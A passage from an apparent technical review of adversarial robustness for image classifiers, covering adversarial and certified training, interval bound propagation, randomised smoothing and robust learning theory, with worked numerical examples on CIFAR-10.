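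Earlier sections gave several explanations for this decline, including the attacker's surrogate loss, labels that no longer fit the altered images, and memorised hard examples. The experiments with synthetic data favour those based on memorising a small training set. Without early stopping, Wu, Song and colleagues raised their larger transformer's robust accuracy from 72.2% to 75.0% by training it five times as long. They trained with TRADES, whose attack also uses a surrogate loss, so a surrogate does not by itself make robustness decline, though it might still do harm when training images are scarce.

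### Looking for the trade between single points and confidence

Adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary networks, although one might expect them to be very confident about most images if averaging makes training give up some points in exchange for confidence on the rest. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that robust networks typically give the right label a probability of 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues had found the same difference in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022).

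This doesn't refute the argument about averaging, which concerns training images under attack. For its probabilities to match its success rate, a network that withstands attacks on 70% of new images should not be much more than 70% confident under attack. Many training recipes also use label smoothing, which can lower confidence directly by replacing the target of 100% for the right label with a lower one. A smoothing of 0.1 over ten labels gives a target of 91%, and the 0.4 that Wu, Song and colleagues used gives 64%. Low confidence also means small scores, and averaging can give up a point only when something limits the size of the scores.

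Adversarially trained classifiers make more robust errors on some classes than on others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Under attack, it classified 67% of cars correctly but only 17% of cats. Without an attack, it classified 93% of cars and 65% of cats correctly, and ordinary training did not produce such a disparity. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so the cats were not outnumbered, as the negative point was in the ten-point example. Minimising the average loss may still favour classes that are easy to protect. But because cats resemble dogs, a classifier that minimised the number of robust errors might also misclassify many cats under attack.

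The clearest case of unprotected training points comes from Dai and colleagues, who trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an ℓ2 budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network's error was still about 60%, not much below the 67% it would get by always answering "ship". Larger networks did slightly better at small budgets and no better at large ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent a better classifier or that training may fail to find one.

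Averaging is another possible cause, and none of these experiments isolates it. A direct test would train the same network twice on the same images, once to minimise the average of the worst-case losses and once to minimise the largest of them, and compare which training images each network leaves unprotected. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, leaving training images unprotected can account directly for only a small part of the test error, because PGD training left 6.5% of them open to the attack. Averaging could still have an indirect effect if it favours classifiers that protect the training images but generalise poorly.

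### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Giving up a point is different from the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues described in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In their example, robustness reduces ordinary accuracy even for a classifier that directly minimises the number of errors. One feature usually equals the label, −1 or +1, but has the wrong sign with a small probability. The other features are only weakly related to the label, and each is normally distributed with mean r for one label and −r for the other.

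Suppose the first feature, which is either −1 or +1, matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 100 weak features with r = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 97.7% of the time, so it predicts the label more accurately than the first feature does. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an attacker can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.2 to −0.2, which reduces the average's accuracy to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature stays 95% accurate, because a shift of 0.4 cannot change that feature's sign. The best classifier therefore depends on whether there is an attack, regardless of the surrogate loss.

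Yang and colleagues reply that this example requires a budget of at least 2r and classes that overlap, whereas the image collections are well separated at the usual budgets. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not the data. In their experiments, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%. That loss has since shrunk, and the leaderboard's best network scores 93.7% on unaltered images. This supports their conclusion, but the newer network is larger and has far more training data, which would also help an ordinary network. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, so some loss remains.

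### Whether other objectives do better

TRADES separates accuracy from robustness. With f(x) for the probabilities the network assigns to the labels and ℓ for cross-entropy, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term doesn't contain the label, so it rewards stable predictions even when they are wrong. A network that returns the same probabilities for every input makes this term zero. The objective also averages over training points, so minimising it can still increase the loss at one point to reduce it at others.

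In Yang and colleagues' comparison, TRADES was 5 percentage points more accurate than PGD training against a ten-step PGD attack. This advantage may disappear with early stopping and stronger attacks, as it did in Robey and colleagues' experiments. The TRADES weight β can also have little effect on robust accuracy. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised it from 2 to 6, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

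Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2020) proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which gives each training point its own perturbation budget. They prove that a fixed budget can have opposite effects on different points. With two labels, let c be the worst-case loss at a point under a budget ε. If training lowers this loss, the smallest perturbation that causes a loss of c becomes larger. When ε is smaller than the point's distance to the decision boundary, the size of this perturbation is a lower bound on that distance, and training raises it. When ε is larger, the size is only an upper bound, so the distance may shrink even as training raises the bound.

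For example, if a linear score has a margin of 4 at a point, and the margin falls by 1 for each unit of the attacker's budget, the distance to the boundary is 4. If training changes the margin to 1.5 and the rate to 0.5, the distance falls to 3.

| Budget | Worst-case margin before | Worst-case margin after | Logistic loss before | Logistic loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
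| 8 | −4 | −2.5 | 4.02 | 2.58 |

The change raises the loss at a budget of 2, so training would discourage it, but lowers the loss at a budget of 8, even though it moves the boundary closer to the point. When the budget is too large for a point, smaller scores there therefore reduce the loss, which may also help explain the low confidence of adversarially trained networks.

MMA training avoids this by attacking each correctly classified point with approximately the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, and lowering the loss there. It stops increasing a point's distance from the boundary once that distance passes a chosen maximum. The objective still sums over points, so a gain in distance at one point can offset a loss at another. On RobustBench, the MMA-trained network has a robust accuracy of 41.44% and an accuracy of 84.36% on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network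 scores 44.04% and 87.14%, but it is deeper and two and a half times as wide, so the comparison does not show which objective is better.

For reweighting, two more closely matched models can be compared. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) gives more weight to training points that PGD can push across the boundary in few steps. With a WideResNet-28-10 and extra training data, it reaches 59.64% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which does not reweight points this way, reaches 59.53% with the same network design and also uses extra data. The 0.11-point difference is too small to show any benefit from reweighting. This is consistent with *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, which reports that such methods do poorly against stronger attacks.

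Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), changes what the network should do under attack. The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives a wrong label the highest confidence. The training target then depends on the size of that perturbation. For an unaltered image the target is the right label with certainty, and at the full budget it is an equal probability for every label. In between, the weight on the right label is

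$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{\rho}$$

With ρ = 10, the weight is 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half of it. With ten labels, this makes the target probability of the right label 41% at a tenth of the budget and about 10% at half. In use, the classifier rejects inputs when its confidence is below a threshold, so the network no longer has to keep the right label throughout the attacker's range.

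This extends the approach of Wu, Jang and colleagues, who let an existing adversarially trained network reject inputs and found that this helped mainly at small budgets. Scores for confidence-calibrated training are not comparable with the robust accuracies above, because a rejected attack counts as a success for the defender, while a rejected unaltered image counts against the defender separately. A fair test also needs an attack that searches for confident errors, since one that stops at the first wrong label may find only inputs that the classifier would reject.

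## What can be proved about a trained classifier

The robust accuracies in the previous section come from specific attacks, and stronger attacks could lower them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction at a given input, so no later attack can overturn it. Someone training a classifier may want a certificate for one input, certificates for every training point, or some assurance about unseen inputs. Adversarial training alone provides none of these for a neural network.

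### Why a failed attack is not a certificate

The loss PGD finds at an input is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a failed attack does not prove the input safe. A certificate requires a lower bound on the margin that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

Computing the lowest margin exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Programs called verifiers therefore take one of two approaches. Incomplete verifiers quickly compute a bound that may be too pessimistic. Complete verifiers always reach the right answer given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

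Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained seven-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD. AutoAttack failed on 72.4% of the test images at a budget of 2 levels, and on 42.0% at 8 levels. At each budget, they ran a complete verifier on the first ten images for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it proved none of them robust. They report certified accuracy of about zero, although zero out of ten is statistically compatible with a true share of provably robust images as high as 26%.

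### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to bound the margin from below. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that must contain it, and calculates the intervals layer by layer.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the score is h₁ − 2h₂. The input is (0.5, 0.4), its label is +1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.15.

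| Quantity | Without an attack | Interval at budget 0.1 | Interval at budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

The lowest possible score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. At a budget of 0.1 this is 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is positive, so the input has a certificate.

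At a budget of 0.15, the classifier is robust at this input, but IBP cannot certify it because the lower bound on the score is −0.2. The true lowest score is 0.1, at the input (0.65, 0.25). The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the largest h₂, which requires a high x₁, and no single input can produce both. IBP can certify the input only up to a budget of 0.117, although the distance to the boundary is 0.175.

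A complete verifier can close this gap by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. At a budget of 0.15, h₁ is always active, but h₂ may be active or inactive. If h₂ is active, the score is exactly −x₁ + 3x₂, which is at least 0.1 within the budget. If it is inactive, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The score is positive in both cases, so the input is safe. The number of cases can double with each undecided neuron, so 50 of them could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

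### Training on the bound

Certified training changes the network so that such bounds become useful. IBP training calculates the lowest possible score of the right label and the highest possible score of each wrong label, and minimises the cross-entropy computed from those scores. In the example, with a budget of 0.1, the loss without an attack is 0.40, the true worst-case loss is 0.55 and the IBP loss is 0.64.

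The IBP loss is never below the worst-case loss, so its average, unlike PGD's, gives a valid upper bound on errors. But intervals widen from layer to layer, so at first the bound on a deep network is far too loose to train on. Practitioners therefore start with a small perturbation budget and raise it gradually.

Training with tighter bounds surprisingly produces worse networks than training with IBP. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. The first is that tighter bounds make the objective less continuous and harder to minimise. The second is that IBP training, unlike the alternatives, produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight.

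IBP training also lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, so newer methods combine it with an attack:

- SABR uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation and calculates intervals over a small box around it, instead of over the whole budget.
- MTL-IBP minimises α times the IBP loss plus 1 − α times the loss PGD finds.
- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD part with a comparison between two networks. The network in training must give a perturbed image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives the unaltered image.

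These combined losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. In the small network at a budget of 0.15, the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the IBP loss is 0.80. If PGD found no input with a higher loss than the unaltered one, its loss would be 0.40, and an equal mixture of the two would give 0.60, which is below the true worst-case loss. The certificates therefore come entirely from a verifier run on the trained network.

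### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. Melis and colleagues give the following figures, in per cent. CC-DIST is another method that uses a teacher, and the last row gives figures for AD-CERT's PGD-trained teachers.

| Training method | Unaltered images, 2 levels | Certified, 2 levels | Unaltered images, 8 levels | Certified, 8 levels |
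|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| PGD | 88.67 | About 0 | 73.55 | About 0 |

At 8 levels, training a network that can be certified means giving up a lot of accuracy. The AD-CERT network is less accurate than its teacher by 20 percentage points on unaltered images and by 5 points under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy is less than half the 73.7% that the best leaderboard network scores under attack, although that network is far larger and was also trained on synthetic images.

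SortNet does best at 8 levels because its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so a perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most ε. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most 2ε, which means that a perturbation smaller than half the margin between the top two scores can't change the predicted class. This certified distance can be computed directly from the scores, without a search.

The other methods hardly differ at 8 levels. In a separate comparison with the same settings, AD-CERT certified 35.60% of the images, 0.08 percentage points more than the published figure for CC-DIST. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods with equal care and concluded that progress at this budget has stalled. In their comparison, even plain IBP was among the best methods for users who prioritise accuracy on unaltered images.

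They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every method they tested on CIFAR-10 gave worse combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. Each certificate is valid either way, but the published share of certified images is higher than should be expected on new images.

### Giving up points, and knowing which

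Certified training still minimises an average loss, so it can leave individual points misclassified. In the ten-point example, the score depends on one input coordinate and IBP calculates the score's range exactly, so the IBP loss equals the worst-case loss. With a slope of 1 and a budget of 0.4, IBP training puts the threshold at −1.62, as adversarial training does, and misclassifies the only negative point.

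A verifier then certifies the nine positive points and finds that the negative one fails. The average loss of 0.307 does not show which point training failed to make robust. To guarantee robustness on all training points, one can require the verifier to certify each of them.

A verifier may also run out of time on large networks. At 2 levels, the AD-CERT network has certificates for 6,508 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It misclassifies 3,161 with or without an attack, and the remaining 331 are undecided. Kaulen and colleagues' verification of their MTL-IBP networks at 2 levels took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and gave the same ranking of the networks.

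Certificates are also possible after deployment, when an attacker may already have altered the input. If the prediction cannot change within ε of the image received, and the original image lies within that distance, both images get the same label, though it may be wrong.

### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds become too loose on very large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by never looking inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the label that the network, called the base classifier, gives most often. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved that if one label has a probability p above 1/2 under this noise, the smoothed classifier returns that label for every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

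$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the certified distances are 0.32 and 0.58.

The proof bounds how much an attacker can reduce the label's probability. Moving the input by r moves all the noisy inputs by r. The probability falls most when the region where the base classifier returns the label has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. It then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 until r reaches R. The argument depends on the base classifier only through p, so it works for any model, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises. But the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may remain easy to attack.

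Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the procedure uses a lower confidence limit estimated from random samples. At a confidence level of 99.9%, unlucky samples lead to a false certificate for at most about one input in a thousand. If the limit is correct for a given input, the certificate covers every perturbation of that input within the distance.

Sampling takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 samples per ImageNet photograph, which comes to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 photographs. The number of samples also limits the distance that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 samples give the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit for p is 0.99993 and R is 3.8σ. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a shift of 8 levels in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so certifying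 the image against it requires σ of at least 0.46.

Few networks can classify images with so much noise added. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that even at ordinary noise levels, useful certificates require a base classifier trained for the purpose, typically on noisy images.

Small changes to the procedure can invalidate the formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy inputs. If 90% of the remaining inputs get one label, setting p to 0.9 would give a distance of 1.28σ. But the proof applies to the fraction of all noisy inputs that are both kept and given that label, which is only 9%. If 1% are kept and given another label, comparing 9% with 1% gives a valid distance of only 0.49σ.

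### From test images to unseen data

A certified accuracy supports a statistical claim about new inputs. If 65% of 10,000 independently drawn test images have certificates, with 95% confidence the share in the whole population is within about one percentage point of 65%. This holds only if the test images come from the same population as future inputs and the trainer did not use them to choose settings. An attacker who selects the inputs can still pick those without certificates.

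Learning theorists want a stronger guarantee, one that follows from the training procedure itself. Such guarantees are starting to give useful bounds on ordinary error. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports upper bounds of 12.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. Robust error is harder to control, even in theory.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, study which classes of classifiers one can learn robustly from examples. They measure the complexity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, if the VC dimension is finite, then with enough examples the classifier with the fewest training errors has nearly the lowest population error in the class, whatever the population.

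One way to learn a robust classifier is to pick the one in a given class with the lowest robust training error. Montasser and colleagues prove that this can fail, however many training examples are used, even when the class has a VC dimension of 1 and contains a classifier with zero robust error. The same is true of every other proper learner, meaning a learner that must choose its classifier from the class.

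### Hidden weak spots

A small version of the construction shows how this happens. It has 30 points, all labelled +1, so far apart that an attacker can never turn two of them into the same input. Every classifier in the class labels all 30 correctly when there is no attack. But each classifier also answers −1 at ten other inputs, each within the attacker's reach of a different point, so it is vulnerable at exactly ten of the 30 points. The class has one classifier for every choice of ten points, and no two classifiers share any of the inputs where they answer −1.

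The VC dimension is only 1, because no pair of hidden spots can receive all four possible labellings. Two spots that belong to the same classifier always get the same label, and no classifier labels both spots −1 if they belong to different classifiers.

Suppose the population consists of the 20 points that one of these classifiers protects, all equally common, and the learner sees ten examples. At least 20 of the 30 points remain unseen, of which ten are outside the population and at least ten are inside. The learner can reach zero robust training error by choosing a classifier that is vulnerable only at unseen points. But the examples give no information about which unseen points belong to the population, so on average at least five of the classifier's ten vulnerable points do, which gives an average robust error of at least 25%.

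More examples would solve this problem, so Montasser and colleagues build such a class for every sample size and combine these classes into one whose VC dimension is still at most 1. For each sample size and each proper learner, there is a population on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class. In the example, it can simply answer +1 everywhere, a function with no hidden spots. Montasser and colleagues prove that an improper learner can succeed for every class with a finite VC dimension and every kind of attacker. The number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

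The construction also shows that a learner can meet the stricter goal of protecting every training point at the given budget and still fail on new points.

However, the theorem doesn't show that neural networks behave like this class. The class's weak spots are placed so that protecting one point gives the learner no information about the others, whereas a network uses the same weights for all images. The theorem also guarantees failure only for some population, which need not resemble photographs. If the patterns of robust errors that a class can produce have a finite VC dimension, minimising robust training error works. The theorem shows that a gap like the one between 93.5% robust accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images can be unavoidable for a proper learner, but it doesn't identify the cause of that gap.

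### Protection against most perturbations

Some researchers aim for probabilistic robustness, which is weaker than protection against every perturbation. A classifier's probabilistic robustness at an input is the share of randomly drawn perturbations under which its prediction is correct. Robey treats it in his thesis as a balance between average and worst-case performance.

Probabilistic robustness is much easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value has a typical length of 5.5, but almost none of it points towards the boundary, so it changes the prediction only about once in 3.5 million draws. An attacker can change the prediction every time with a perturbation about one eleventh as long. Probabilistic robustness therefore suits random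 disturbances, such as sensor noise, better than deliberate attacks.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on it. If γ is the smallest loss at any misclassified input, then

$$\text{share of perturbations that cause an error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average loss under the noise}}{\gamma}$$

The paper writes the numerator as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its proof shows that the numerator equals the average loss. The paper also assumes that γ is positive, which always holds for cross-entropy because the loss on a misclassified input is at least ln 2. An average loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at most about 14% of the random perturbations succeed. The argument is the same as for the saddle-point objective, with an average over noise in place of the maximum.

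Minimising this average directly would be ordinary training on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues instead generate adversarial images with Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise. They then give less weight to images with a high loss. In theory, suitable weights undo the attack's effect and recover the average over the noise. But in practice those weights gave high-loss images almost no weight, so the method uses much milder ones. An image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with no loss.

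An appendix shows that the practical version minimises a quantity between the average and maximum loss over perturbations. If 1% of perturbations cause a loss of 5 and the rest cause none, the average is 0.05 and this quantity is about 0.16. The analysis assumes that Langevin dynamics samples exactly from the intended distribution. With a step size of 0.3, standard Langevin dynamics would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.77 at each step, but the experiments used 0.001. The experimental procedure is therefore much closer to a gradient attack than to the sampling in the theorem.

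The table below shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give estimates of probabilistic robustness from 100 random perturbations per image, at two perturbation scales.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD attack, 8 levels | Random, scale 0.1 | Random, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
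| MART | 78.56% | 51.30% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Some shares in the last two columns exceed the accuracy on unaltered images, so they presumably count only images the network classifies correctly. Compared with PGD training, the new method gains 0.3 points at the smaller scale and 3.6 at the larger, but loses 13 points under the PGD attack. Zhang and colleagues call this loss nominal, which is hard to accept if anyone may attack the classifier.

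They attribute part of the gain to the weights. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights from a larger network lowered probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0%. Weights that differ by half a per cent seem unlikely to cause such a drop. There is only one figure per network, so differences between training runs could also explain it.

Randomised smoothing can turn probabilistic robustness into a worst-case guarantee. If a network gives the right label under 90% of Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation σ, its smoothed version returns that label for every perturbation of size up to 1.28σ.

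### Guarantees by method

The table assumes a fixed budget and norm unless it states otherwise. V is the average worst-case loss.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Data covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or BETA training of a network | Robust error, from below only | Inputs attacked | None |
| Saddle-point objective with an exact attacker | Robust error, at most V/ln 2 | Points in the average | The attacker finds the true maximum |
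| Adversarial training of a linear classifier | Distance to the boundary, at least the budget | Every training point | Budget below the maximal budget; training drives the loss close enough to zero |
| IBP training | Average worst-case loss, from above | Points in the average | None |
| SABR, MTL-IBP or AD-CERT, then a verifier | Lowest margin within the budget | Each input certified | The verifier finishes in time |
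| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 distance to the smoothed classifier's boundary | Each input sampled | Gaussian noise; a small chance of a false certificate |
| Certified accuracy on a test set | Average robust error | Unseen inputs from the same population | Independent test inputs, not used to choose settings |
| Improper learner of Montasser and colleagues | Robust error compared with the best in the class | Unseen inputs from the same population | Finite VC dimension; possibly a very large sample |
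| Probabilistic adversarial training | Share of random perturbations that cause an error | Inputs where the average loss is known | Perturbations follow the stated distribution |
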